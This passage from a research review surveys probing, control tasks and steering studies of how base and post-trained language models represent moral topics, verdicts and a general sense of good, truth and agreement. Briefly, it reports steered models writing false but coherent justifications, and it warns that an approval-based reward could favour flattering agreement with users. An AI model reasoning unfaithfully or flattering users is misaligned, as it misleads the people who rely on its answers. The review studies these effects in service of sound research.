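Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe has found information in the hidden states or has just learned the task by itself. They studied probes that identified nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they invented a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary received a random label. "Cat" might count as a verb every time it appeared. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang define

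selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the control showed that the flexible one could memorise almost anything. This is one reason to prefer linear probes when looking for representations of good, harm and truth.

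Researchers still disagree about how to design the controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need controls but argues that random labels make the task unnatural. The control gives a word the same label everywhere, although an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the ideal probe for the control task would only memorise labels. The basic method has lasted, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a check on high accuracy.

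A selective probe can still detect the wrong property. Suppose most of the fraudulent emails in a collection are urgent and most of the honest ones are calm. A probe that detects only urgency will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it will look selective. To discover the error, a researcher needs a control whose labels are still correlated with urgency.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for a different problem. The researchers wanted to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task directly when patched in. Earlier and later states had different success rates, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on success labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes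 beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equivalent control for the emails is to shuffle the fraud labels among the urgent emails and, separately, among the calm ones. A probe that reads only urgency would then do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, fitted probes to moral scenarios built around duty, consequences, character, fairness and common sense. In the post-trained Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy reached 95% for character and 84% for consequences. But when they reworded scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' outputs often changed. Steering along the probes' directions shifted a model's preference between the options labelled A and B, but did not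 make its choices more ethical. They concluded that the probes had partly learned the wording and layout of the test questions.

### How far causal tests and transfer help

Defenders of the first view can reply that researchers have better evidence than accuracy, starting with steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to see how its output changes. An early example, which Andreas discusses, comes from Alec Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its neurons indicated whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, although the network had never seen the star ratings. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews, so the neuron is unlikely to be an accidental correlate that the network ignored.

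But it doesn't answer the argument about characters, because the neuron represented what the reviewer thought of the product, as someone who holds that view would expect. Andreas uses it as evidence that models infer a writer's intentions and then write accordingly.

Testing a probe on new material can rule out other explanations for its success. If a fraud probe also works on calm, patient frauds, it isn't just detecting urgency, and if it still works after the text is reworded, it isn't just detecting a template. The truth direction that Du and colleagues found in base Llama has passed tests of transfer and steering to some degree, since it worked on an unfamiliar set of statements and steering along it changed the model's answers. The ethics probes that Xu and colleagues built failed when the researchers changed the wording and when they used the probes to steer the model.

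In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein combine requirements like these into four conditions for calling an internal state something like a belief. The state should be accurate about things the model could be expected to have learned. It should be coherent, so it shouldn't mark both a statement and its negation as true. It should be uniform, meaning the same representation works across subjects. Finally, the model should use it in producing its output. The truth direction in base Llama seems to meet the accuracy, uniformity and use conditions to some degree, although it was much more accurate on some unfamiliar sets than on others.

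A state could meet all four conditions and still represent the beliefs of a well-informed character. To test for this, researchers would have to vary the character as well as the subject. They could fit a direction for cruelty on text by many ordinary writers, then give a base model the slave trader's sincere letter home and check whether the direction still classifies the trade as cruel while the model predicts cheerful remarks about profits. If the classification changed to match the trader's view, the model would be representing his opinion. If the trade were still classified as cruel, that would be good evidence for a classification separate from the trader's opinion, though it might still represent the opinion of most other writers.

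## Whether moral content is represented before post-training

Researchers would first need a direction for cruelty to check whether a base model still represents the slave trade as cruel while it writes the trader's cheerful letter. Most have looked for a broader direction that separates text with moral content from text without it. The idea of a "moral direction" goes back to *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases…* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2022), which reported that a language model's vectors for actions correspond to people's judgments of those actions.

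"Moral content" can mean a text's moral topic or a verdict on whether what it describes is right or wrong. News stories about a theft and a rescue share a moral topic, and a model could tell both from a weather report without representing that the theft was wrong and the rescue right. It would need a verdict to tell the theft from the rescue.

### The moral subspace of Olmo 3

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed moral content through 25 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from early pretraining to the finished assistant. The examples were short stories about people's actions, fables, and everyday statements from the ETHICS benchmark. For each of these three collections, Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the average hidden state for neutral texts from the average for moral ones. The three resulting directions span a three-dimensional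 subspace.

Reblitz-Richardson then compared each version of the model with the finished base model, using the cosine of the angle between their directions:

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. After 1,000 training steps the cosine was already 0.869, an angle of about 30 degrees, and by the end of pretraining it had reached 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, the first stage of post-training, reduced it to 0.757. It then stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 through preference training and reinforcement learning.

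The base model's direction and the assistant's have a cosine of 0.757, an angle of about 40 degrees. That is a sizeable difference, but two random directions in Olmo 3's hidden states, which have 4,096 numbers each, would typically have a cosine of about 0.01. Much of the base model's direction therefore remains in the assistant.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training reorients the model's "moral comprehension" in a single rigid rotation, without teaching it again. One cosine can't establish that, because it doesn't capture all the ways a three-dimensional subspace can change. Fine-tuning may also rotate the directions for many other properties. If the direction for past tense also turned by 40 degrees, the rotation would not be specific to morality.

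The early result is more useful because it removes one of the main worries about recent base models, that such a direction comes from example conversations in the training data. In Olmo 3, the direction was mostly in place after 1,000 steps of pretraining. The main stage of pretraining lasted about 1.4 million steps, and the example conversations came afterwards, in midtraining.

### What the contrast leaves out

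The bigger problem is that the moral examples include greed as well as honesty and kindness. One of Reblitz-Richardson's illustrative pairs contrasts "She returned the extra change the cashier had handed her by mistake" with a neutral sentence about a woman counting her change. In another, a driver stops to help a fallen cyclist, while the neutral driver waits at a traffic light. A third contrasts a greedy dog that loses its bone with a dog that trots home. Averaging the moral examples tends to cancel whatever distinguishes good acts from bad ones and to keep whatever they share, such as raising a moral question. The resulting directions therefore can't show that Olmo 3 represents honesty as better than greed.

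The contrast was probably also easy. A linear probe separated moral from neutral text with 100% accuracy in all 25 versions, which might not require much more than recognizing words. An earlier paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), mostly concerns a small base model, Olmo 2 1B, and 240 pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A classifier given only the words in each sentence scored 86%. Probes on the hidden states averaged 94% by step 4,000 and barely improved after that. At step 4,000, probes still couldn't reliably tell normal sentences from ones with scrambled grammar. They reached 70% accuracy at this by step 6,000. The model had apparently learned which words are morally loaded before it had learned much about sentence structure.

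Reblitz-Richardson suspected that accuracy did not reflect later progress, so measured how much random noise could be added to the hidden states before the probe failed. When the noise was scaled to the size of the hidden states, this tolerance was nearly constant from step 4,000 to step 36,000. Without that scaling, it kept changing throughout training, mostly because the hidden states changed in size.

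Explicit moral teaching made little difference to probe accuracy either. Starting from the model at step 1,000, Reblitz-Richardson trained one copy on fables and fairy tales, another on statements like "Stealing is wrong", and a third on Darwin's writing. The best probe on each copy was 74% or 75% accurate. The copy trained on moral statements was slightly less robust to noise than the others, perhaps because it had memorised a few sentence patterns.

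Probes can also learn the form of a test instead of its content, as Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan's ethics probes partly did. A direction built from ETHICS might have the same fault, because ETHICS covers the same five areas as their scenarios. The Olmo 3 study includes a check for this using paraphrases. Accuracy was 67% on the original short stories and 68% on paraphrases, 97% on both versions of the fables, and 70% on ETHICS statements compared with 76% on paraphrases. Wording doesn't seem to explain these results, although accuracy on the short stories and ETHICS was well below 100%.

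Reblitz-Richardson also built a direction that separates text in an assistant's voice from text in a neutral voice. In the base model, 51% of this direction's length lay within the moral subspace. For comparison, 54% of the length of the direction from the short stories lay within the space defined by the other two moral directions. The subspace therefore captures an assistant's tone of voice almost as well as it captures a new set of moral stories, so "moral" may be too narrow a name for it.

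A more direct experiment would be fairly easy to run because ETHICS already labels everyday acts as wrong or acceptable. A researcher could build a direction from those labels and track it across the same 25 versions.

### Different kinds of moral concern

A model that represents only topics could still represent them in some detail. Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted a separate probe for each of the six foundations in three Olmo base models.

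In Olmo 2 1B, the six moral directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.26, so they were distinct but partly overlapped. Directions for six contrasts unrelated to morality, such as past versus present tense and formal versus informal style, averaged only 0.013. The overlap between the moral directions is therefore not just a side effect of fitting six probes.

Comparing any distinctive text with bland text can create a shared direction that has nothing to do with morality. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six kinds of non-moral text with a single set of neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. The moral probes avoided this problem because each moral sentence was matched with its own neutral partner. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, this matching didn't rule out the possibility that the moral sentences were simply more emotional than their partners.

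The same paper fitted probes to 300 dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. It concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". There is some evidence that the model represents the tension, since each dilemma's direction overlapped more with the directions for its own two concerns than with those for other concerns, though only about 12% of it lay in the plane defined by its own two. But the results don't show that the model lacks a judgment. The probes separated dilemmas from neutral text and didn't test for whether the nurse was right, so they couldn't have found a judgment even if the model had one.

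In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a tighter contrast and a wider range of models. They studied seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, along with the post-trained version of each. For each of five moral foundations, they collected about 200 one-sentence scenes of someone doing wrong, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. From the average hidden state for these scenes, they subtracted the average for scenes in which someone merely breaks a social convention. Since people break norms in both sets, the resulting direction has to capture something specific to moral wrongs, which is a little closer to a moral judgment than detecting misbehavior in general. But neither set contains good acts, so the contrast still doesn't test whether a model separates right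 from wrong.

The researchers tested these directions on Reddit posts and describe the results as alignment with human judgments. The people who judged the posts labelled which moral concern each one expressed and didn't rate how wrong anything in it was. The researchers did collect ratings of wrongness from 39 participants, but only to check that the scenes written by an AI model were comparable to the original ones.

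In the base models, posts about a given concern scored higher on its direction than comparison posts did for all 35 combinations of model and foundation, but the differences were modest. In a typical base model, the direction for authority would rank a post about authority above a comparison post about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For loyalty the figure was 56%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the directions separate the posts, because Yu and colleagues measured each one at the layer where the separation was greatest. In a third of the layers of base Llama-3.1-8B, posts about a concern scored lower than the comparison posts. After post-training, this happened in only 4% of layers.

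Post-training affected the models differently. It made care much easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity easier to separate in Mistral, but made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. This fits the Olmo 3 result reasonably well. Pretraining produces a rough representation of moral topics, and each developer's post-training changes it differently.

The two projects disagree about how these topics relate. The theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. Neither project found those groups, although Reblitz-Richardson's test was too small to rule them out. In the Olmo models, the most consistent pairing was care with sanctity. Yu and colleagues found that sanctity was separate from all the other topics in 12 of their 14 models. How the topics group probably depends a good deal on which sentences the researchers chose.

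Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into thousands of simpler features, to look for smaller components of these directions. In base Llama-3.1-8B, features that matched the care direction responded to text about early childhood and about safety policy, and two that they assigned to sanctity responded to Christian education for children. In base Qwen3-30B, several features for authority responded to text about the founding of institutions. These are all topics, and a model could represent them without representing whether a particular parent, priest or official had acted well.

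### What steering changed

Yu and colleagues then steered the models as they answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which uses a five-point scale to measure how much a person cares about each foundation. They limited each steering vector to 20% of the typical length of a hidden state. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering harder towards a foundation raised its score roughly in proportion.

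The roughly proportional effect is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a small push in almost any direction will produce one, and for each combination the researchers chose the layer where the score responded most strongly in the expected direction. The scores of some base models also moved very little. According to the slopes in the paper, the largest push raised the score of base Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.08 points, compared with 0.28 for the post-trained version. For Mistral, the figures were 0.03 and 0.52. In the Qwen models, however, the base versions responded two to four times as strongly as the post-trained ones.

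A test on a different questionnaire is more convincing. Yu and colleagues steered each model away from authority and towards care, then measured six scores for values such as tradition, conformity and concern for others. All six scores moved as psychologists would predict in five of the seven base models, but only one did in base Qwen3-30B and none did in base Mistral. So in most of these base models, the directions affect which values the answers express. This doesn't decide between the main views, because someone who thinks that base models only represent characters would say that steering changed which kind of person the model was predicting, and traditionalists and liberals answer questionnaires differently.

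### Holding the act fixed

The best evidence about verdicts comes from a less prominent part of Reblitz-Richardson's work on Olmo 2 1B. This part uses 200 pairs of sentences in which the act stays the same and a word or two changes how it looks morally. One pair is "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". Both sentences are about lying, so a probe that only detects a moral topic should do no better than chance at telling them apart.

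The pairs come in four types. Some change the motive, as in that example, and some change what happens as a result. Others change who is affected, such as whether a hungry or a wealthy stranger receives the last loaf of bread. The rest change somebody's role or situation, as when a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner or a guilty one. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of their key words. The probe averaged 85% accuracy over the four possible tests and never fell below 80%. A classifier given only which words were present was 60% accurate.

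This ability appeared later than the ability to spot loaded words. Accuracy on the unfamiliar type was 55% before training, 67% after 2,000 steps and 78% after 5,000, then levelled off at about 82% around step 9,000. All of these versions come from the first 76 billion of the model's roughly 2.2 trillion training tokens, so assistant conversations added late in training can't explain the result.

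The comparison with the word-based classifier slightly favors the probe. That classifier treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated symbols, but a language model's vectors for them are probably similar, because both words are pleasant and appear in similar contexts. A probe could transfer from one type of pair to another by detecting how pleasant the words are, without combining them with the act. The loaf of bread example counts against this explanation, because "hungry" is a less pleasant word than "wealthy", yet giving bread to the hungry stranger is the better act, and the probe did well on that type too. But a few such pairs can't settle whether the probe detects moral verdicts or a broader sense of good and bad.

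Some of the labels are also debatable. A judge who takes a gift to free an innocent prisoner may well have taken a bribe, and there is little wrong with giving bread to someone rich. The labels record which of two sentences most readers would think morally better, so a probe that matches them could be detecting the model's representation of common opinion.

The evidence that base models represent moral topics is therefore strong. It comes from models of very different sizes from several developers, and in the Olmo models the representation appears within the first few thousand training steps. The evidence that base models represent moral verdicts is weaker, because it comes mainly from 200 pairs of sentences and one model with about a billion parameters. Reblitz-Richardson had not run that test on Olmo 3, so the subspace that survives post-training in that model may not contain the information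 that distinguishes a protective lie from a cruel one.

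## Whether the representation is moral or a general sense of good and bad

A probe that distinguishes a protective lie from a cruel one may be detecting that the protective lie is morally better, or only that it is better in some broader sense. The difference matters if developers use the probe's output as a reward. People call an act good because it is kind, a plan good because it is prudent, a sentence good because it is well written and a harvest good because it is large. A reward based only on what these have in common might be higher for a polite email announcing a fake lottery win than for a blunt warning that the lottery is a fraud.

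### Three explanations of one pair

Liga and colleagues tested this on seven base models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and on the post-trained version of each. Suppose that patching one attention head from their phrase about comforting a crying child into the one about mocking the child moves the model's next word from "wrong" towards "right". The head may respond specifically to kindness and cruelty. It may instead respond to whether someone has behaved well by any standard, in which case it should matter just as much for "Greeting the host when you arrive at a party" and "Avoiding the host". Or it may respond to the word "morally", which ends both phrases about the child. In that case it should also matter for a phrase about the harvest followed by "morally", and stop mattering when the word is removed.

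The researchers therefore wrote several kinds of pairs. Their annotators accepted 227, of which 80 were moral, 107 differed by another norm (prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence) and 40 were descriptive, such as the harvest after steady rain or after severe drought. The annotators also rated how far each difference was a moral matter, on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs that differed by another norm averaged 0.2. Each pair appeared with and without the word "morally". Two opening sentences, which call a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad, made the models more likely to continue with a word of praise or blame.

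The model's verdict is a single number S, the total probability of 14 approving words minus that of 14 disapproving words. The researchers patched one head at a time from the better version into the worse one and recorded the change e in S. They then divided each head's effect by the total for all heads:

share of head h = |e_h| / Σ |e_k|

where the sum runs over every head k in the model. The division is important because raw effects are misleading. In base Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on an earlier set of moral pairs than on pairs about things like the weather. Someone who stopped there might have concluded that most of the model's heads specialise in morality, when in fact nearly every head simply had larger effects on that set of prompts.

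### The same heads for morals and manners

For each model, Liga and colleagues picked the ten heads that looked most moral on the earlier pairs and tested them on the new ones. Heads that specialise in morality should have a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. Across the 14 models, the ratio of the moral share to the non-moral share was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. For the seven base models alone, the averages were about 0.99 and 0.88. These heads therefore account for at least as large a share of the effect when the model judges manners or evidence as when it judges cruelty. They don't depend on the word "morally", since without it they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads.

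The heads seem to respond to whether something good or bad is happening to a person, even if nobody has done anything right or wrong. They had about a fifth more of the effect on pairs about norms than on descriptive pairs, but the descriptive pairs were all about things. When the researchers wrote 58 more about people's luck, such as winning or losing the raffle at a village fair, the difference disappeared in prompts without the word "morally" and shrank by about half in prompts with it.

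To check that the models depend on these heads, the researchers replaced the heads' output with its average over all prompts. They tested 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, including "I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people" and "I smothered the crying baby in my arms". Depending on the prompt, the replacement removed a median of 37% to 39% of the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The difference didn't shrink at all in three cases, all involving post-trained models.

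The models still ranked the scenarios fairly well without the heads. With one of the prompts, the chance that an acceptable scenario outscored an unacceptable one fell only from 90% to 86%, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the verdict. In two base models, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, replacing some random sets of ten heads also eliminated the preferences on the new pairs. A gentler test, which replaced the heads' output only at the last token, gave clearer results for base models. Without the word "morally", it removed 6% to 29% of their preference on moral pairs and 8% to 30% on pairs about other norms. In all seven base models, this was more than any of 20 random sets removed.

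These tests are limited because they read the verdict from words like "good" and "wrong". When the models instead chose between the two versions by answering "A" or "B", the ten heads mattered more than every random set on moral pairs in only 6 of the 14 models. Some of what the heads do may therefore be specific to producing words of praise and blame.

Directions matter more than heads for a reward, because a probe scores text along a direction. Liga and colleagues built one direction from the better and worse versions of the moral pairs, and another from those of the pairs about other norms. Three quarters of the way through the models, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.72 to 0.94. The direction from descriptive pairs was nearly as close to the moral one, at 0.62 to 0.88. Adding a direction built from judgments of conduct made all 14 models more favourable about everything, including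 the harvests. It also raised the scores of both versions of a pair, so the models approved more of mocking the child as well as of comforting it.

### The models still represent which standard applies

The models could distinguish moral matters from other kinds. Liga and colleagues ended each phrase with "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities the models gave to words such as "morality", "manners" and "evidence". After five examples, the base models' choices matched the annotators' for 84% to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing. Without examples, they matched for 54% to 69%.

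The models' hidden states also distinguished moral from non-moral cases when the subject stayed the same. The researchers wrote 35 matched cases, most of which changed only who would suffer, such as "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" versus "your own seatbelt". Endangering the child is a moral matter, while endangering oneself is mainly imprudent. A classifier trained on the hidden states for the main pairs picked out the moral case about 90% of the time.

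This information had little effect on the verdict. The researchers tested this in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. They found the direction that makes moral words such as "ethics" more likely than words for other standards, then removed it from the hidden state or swapped it for another standard's direction. In seven of the eight models, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2% to 11%, and other preferences fell less or not at all. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, one of the four base models. In the other three base models, the moral preference fell by at most 8%.

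Experiments on individual neurons gave a similar result. Replacing the activity of a few hundred neurons that responded differently to moral pairs reduced moral preferences by 5% to 9% in the three base Llama models and barely changed other preferences. But on the seatbelt cases and similar ones, replacing the same neurons' activity in Llama-3.2-1B affected the moral and prudential versions almost equally, by 5.9% and 5.4%. The neurons seem to respond more to subjects that often come up in moral pairs, such as danger, than to morality.

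The word "morally" does explain one set of results. Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separated moral from neutral prompts, and most of the features they found detected that word. In the base models, descriptive phrases followed by "morally" activated these features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did, and the features barely activated without the word. The autoencoders captured little of the difference between the moral and neutral prompts in each pair, so they may have missed better features. Even so, a reward built from prompts that end in "morally" might depend on the word, so it is worth checking that the reward works without it.

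### Goodness, truth or readiness to say yes

The shared direction may extend beyond norms and luck to truth. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked the post-trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". They found the direction along which the hidden states varied most. At the layer they chose, it accounted for 26% of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated with the model's answer at 0.89.

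This direction also affected judgments unrelated to policy. Steering along it changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative, and shifted its choice between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". The researchers then asked the model whether statements such as "'a' comes before 'b' in alphabetical order" were right or wrong, and found the main direction of variation for that task too. The correlation between positions along the two directions was 0.995 for these statements and 0.964 for words with positive or negative meanings. Lu and colleagues concluded that the model represents "what is good" and "what is true" on one shared dimension, which they call the valence-assent axis.

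The figure of 0.995 overstates how similar the directions are. When Lu and colleagues compared the directions themselves, the similarity was 0.640 for letter order and 0.556 for word meanings. The letter statements differ mainly in whether the model is about to answer "right" or "wrong", so any two directions that separate those answers will put the statements in much the same positions. Height and weight likewise separate adults from toddlers in much the same way, although they are different properties. The directions clearly overlap, but a similarity of 0.640 is low enough to allow for a separate representation of truth.

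The axis also seems to track what a model is about to endorse more closely than truth itself. In seven of the eight post-trained models that Lu and colleagues tested, it predicted the model's own answers about letter order better than the correct ones. Gemma-2-9B is the clearest case, because it got only 51% of the questions right. The axis scored 1.000 for predicting that model's answers and 0.706 for predicting the correct ones, where 0.5 is chance.

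The axis could still track either goodness or a readiness to say yes. Agreement can't easily explain the choice between positive and negative words, or the headline results, where the model answered with the arbitrary letters M and N. But approval and agreement usually go together in these tasks, since the model approves by supporting a policy or calling a statement right. A better test would use questions for which "yes" is a condemnation, such as "Is it wrong to mock a crying child?" As the model prepares to answer "yes", its hidden state should move towards the bad end of the axis if the axis tracks goodness, and towards the good end if it tracks agreement.

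Steering along the axis also changed the model's reasoning. The researchers asked for an explanation followed by an answer, and steered the model towards the wrong answer. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". In a question about toads and frogs, it emphasised the differences between the animals and answered "no" when steered one way, and emphasised their classification and answered "yes" when steered the other way. Stronger steering towards the wrong answer produced more of these false but coherent arguments in all eight models. A model's written reasons are therefore a poor independent check on its verdict, because the same steering can change both.

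All of this evidence comes from post-trained models. Training a model to be helpful and agreeable could well strengthen the connection between approving and agreeing. Lu and colleagues suspect that the axis first appears in pretraining, but they leave base models to future work. Liga and colleagues' results make a general direction for goodness in base models quite likely. They are weaker evidence about truth, because their pairs about evidence concern how carefully someone handles a claim, such as whether they verify a surprising statistic before citing it. Du and colleagues found directions for truth in base models, but this doesn't show that goodness shares them.

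### When a bad act lowers the price of a clock

If a model represents different kinds of good with much the same direction, one kind may distort its judgment of another. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested this with sentences that varied independently in morality and grammar. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" and "I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients" each appeared in versions with more and more grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

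The correlation was much higher for some models, at 0.58 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B and 0.33 for the post-trained Gemma-2-9B. On a scale from −10 to +10, Qwen rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, and that of a similarly correct sentence about using retirement savings to fund clean water at 9.29. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral-Small did not differ significantly from people.

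Moral scenes distorted price ratings even more. The researchers placed a watch or clock in the background of each scene and asked what the object was worth. When Qwen rated objects by themselves, its ratings correlated at 0.78 with their real prices. Within the scenes, that correlation fell to 0.24, while the ratings correlated at 0.73 with how moral the act was. The rating scale may partly explain this, since −10 to +10 can suggest bad to good as easily as cheap to expensive.

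But the hidden states showed a similar pattern, and no rating scale was involved there. Cho and colleagues built separate directions for moral, grammatical and economic value from other sentences, and measured where each test sentence fell along them. In the post-trained models, a sentence's position along the grammar and price directions depended partly on the morality of the act. They also reversed the part of each hidden state that lay along the moral direction:

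h′ = h − 2(d · h)d

where d is the moral direction, scaled to length 1. The factor of 2 flips the sign of that part instead of deleting it. At the best layer, this raised the correlation between Qwen's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Moral information was evidently getting in the way.

Base models use rating scales too poorly for the first test, so Cho and colleagues compared only the hidden states of the base and post-trained versions. Moral value correlated significantly with both grammar and price in the base versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Qwen's base and post-trained versions were statistically indistinguishable in the middle layers, so pretraining alone can produce the overlap.

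Moral value can correlate positively or negatively with other qualities, and the sign can change between layers or after post-training. In post-trained Qwen, the correlation between moral and economic value was 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one, where objects in scenes of wrongdoing looked more valuable. In Mistral, the correlations for the base and post-trained versions differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price at the layers the researchers compared. Because correlations range from −1 to 1, a difference greater than 1 means that one version's correlation was positive and the other's was negative. A reward's mistakes may therefore depend on the layer it uses, and may reverse after post-training.

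Morality distorted judgments of grammar and price, but grammar and price hardly affected judgments of morality, either in the models' ratings or in the post-trained models' hidden states. Qwen's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at 0.05 with people's grammar ratings. A moral direction built from well-chosen contrasts may therefore be less mixed with other kinds of value than a direction for grammar or price would be.

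### Different moral theories in one subspace

Morality itself includes several standards, which a reward might also conflate. A lie that saves a life breaks a rule but has good consequences. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (2026) examines how 13 open-weight models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, represent six moral systems, including ones based on duty, consequences and virtue. Each system had a distinct direction, and all the directions lay in one small "endorsement subspace". When the researchers used the directions to change the models' judgments, one could partly replace another, and how well it did so depended on which system's direction it replaced.

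This subspace can be recovered from base models. Supervised fine-tuning reshaped it more than later preference training did. The moral subspace in Olmo 3 also changed most during supervised fine-tuning, but these directions represent approval of something, not just whether a text is about morality.

Some other results suggest more separation between ethical frameworks. Xu and colleagues tested probes trained on one framework on questions from another. A probe trained on duty partly worked for questions of character, but one trained on common-sense morality failed badly on justice. A single direction for moral approval would not produce such uneven results, though these probes also depended on the wording of the test questions.

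Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, asked three post-trained models whether acts were acceptable, sometimes citing a social rule and sometimes asking about the effects on people. The models represented the type of question and the verdict along nearly unrelated directions, with a correlation below 0.04 between positions on the two. Even so, steering along the question-type direction changed the verdicts. The evidence that this direction represents a style of moral reasoning is thin. On 32 newly written questions, the probe identified the type 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword search. Shi's results are also compatible with a general direction for approval, because a model can represent the type of question and still use the same direction to answer both types.

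### What a reward would confuse

A developer could score text along a base model's general direction for approval and train another model to raise that score. Given the raffle results, the clearest risk is that the reward would not distinguish good fortune from good conduct. A story in which a thief gets away and lives happily could score better than one in which an honest witness loses her job. Good manners and craft could also raise the score, so a scam email might score higher if it thanked the customer warmly and apologised for the inconvenience. If the base model's direction also includes agreement, as the valence-assent axis seems to in post-trained models, the reward would favour telling users that they are right.

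The developer probably couldn't fix this by simply adding the two directions together to include information about which standard applies. When Liga and colleagues added the direction that distinguishes moral from other normative phrases, in prompts without "morally", every model became more negative about every kind of phrase. In their pairs, moral subjects tend to be grim. A reward that included this direction might discourage a model from discussing fraud or cruelty, even to warn someone.

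A better moral direction would come from examples in which other kinds of good vary independently of moral good or run opposite to it. Cho and colleagues' sentences already do this for grammar and price. The same approach would work for manners and luck, with pairs such as a rude but honest warning and a courteous fraud, or a kind act that ends badly and a cruel one that ends well. A reward that still scored the warning and the kind act higher would be detecting something more specific than pleasantness.

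## Whether the model's answers use what it represents about wrong and harm

A model could have a direction that represents moral wrong separately from bad luck and bad manners, yet not use it when answering. The first of the three main views expects some gap between what a model represents and how it answers, but if the direction never affected any answer, only the researcher's probe would use it. Researchers have tested whether the direction affects answers with questions about whether an act was justified and with requests that may be harmful.

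### One story, two tellings

In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of 100 moral dilemmas from the fantasy series *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. In one dilemma, a servant called Hodor dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version stresses that he didn't hesitate. In the condemning version, he never understood what his companions were asking of him, and they used him and left him there.

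The researchers asked whether the actions were justified and compared the model's logits for "Yes" and "No". A logit is the score that a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. For each dilemma,

shift = [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] after the sympathetic version − [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] after the condemning version

They ran the same prompts through Google's Gemma-3-4B before and after post-training.

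| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy, sympathetic vs condemning | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift towards "Yes", in logits | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Dilemmas with a shift towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Cosine between framing and answer directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A shift of 12.18 logits multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by nearly 200,000, while a shift of 0.04 multiplies them by 1.04. The confidence interval implies that a typical dilemma moved the base model's answer by only about 0.6 logits either way, so the small average doesn't seem to come from large effects in opposite directions cancelling out.

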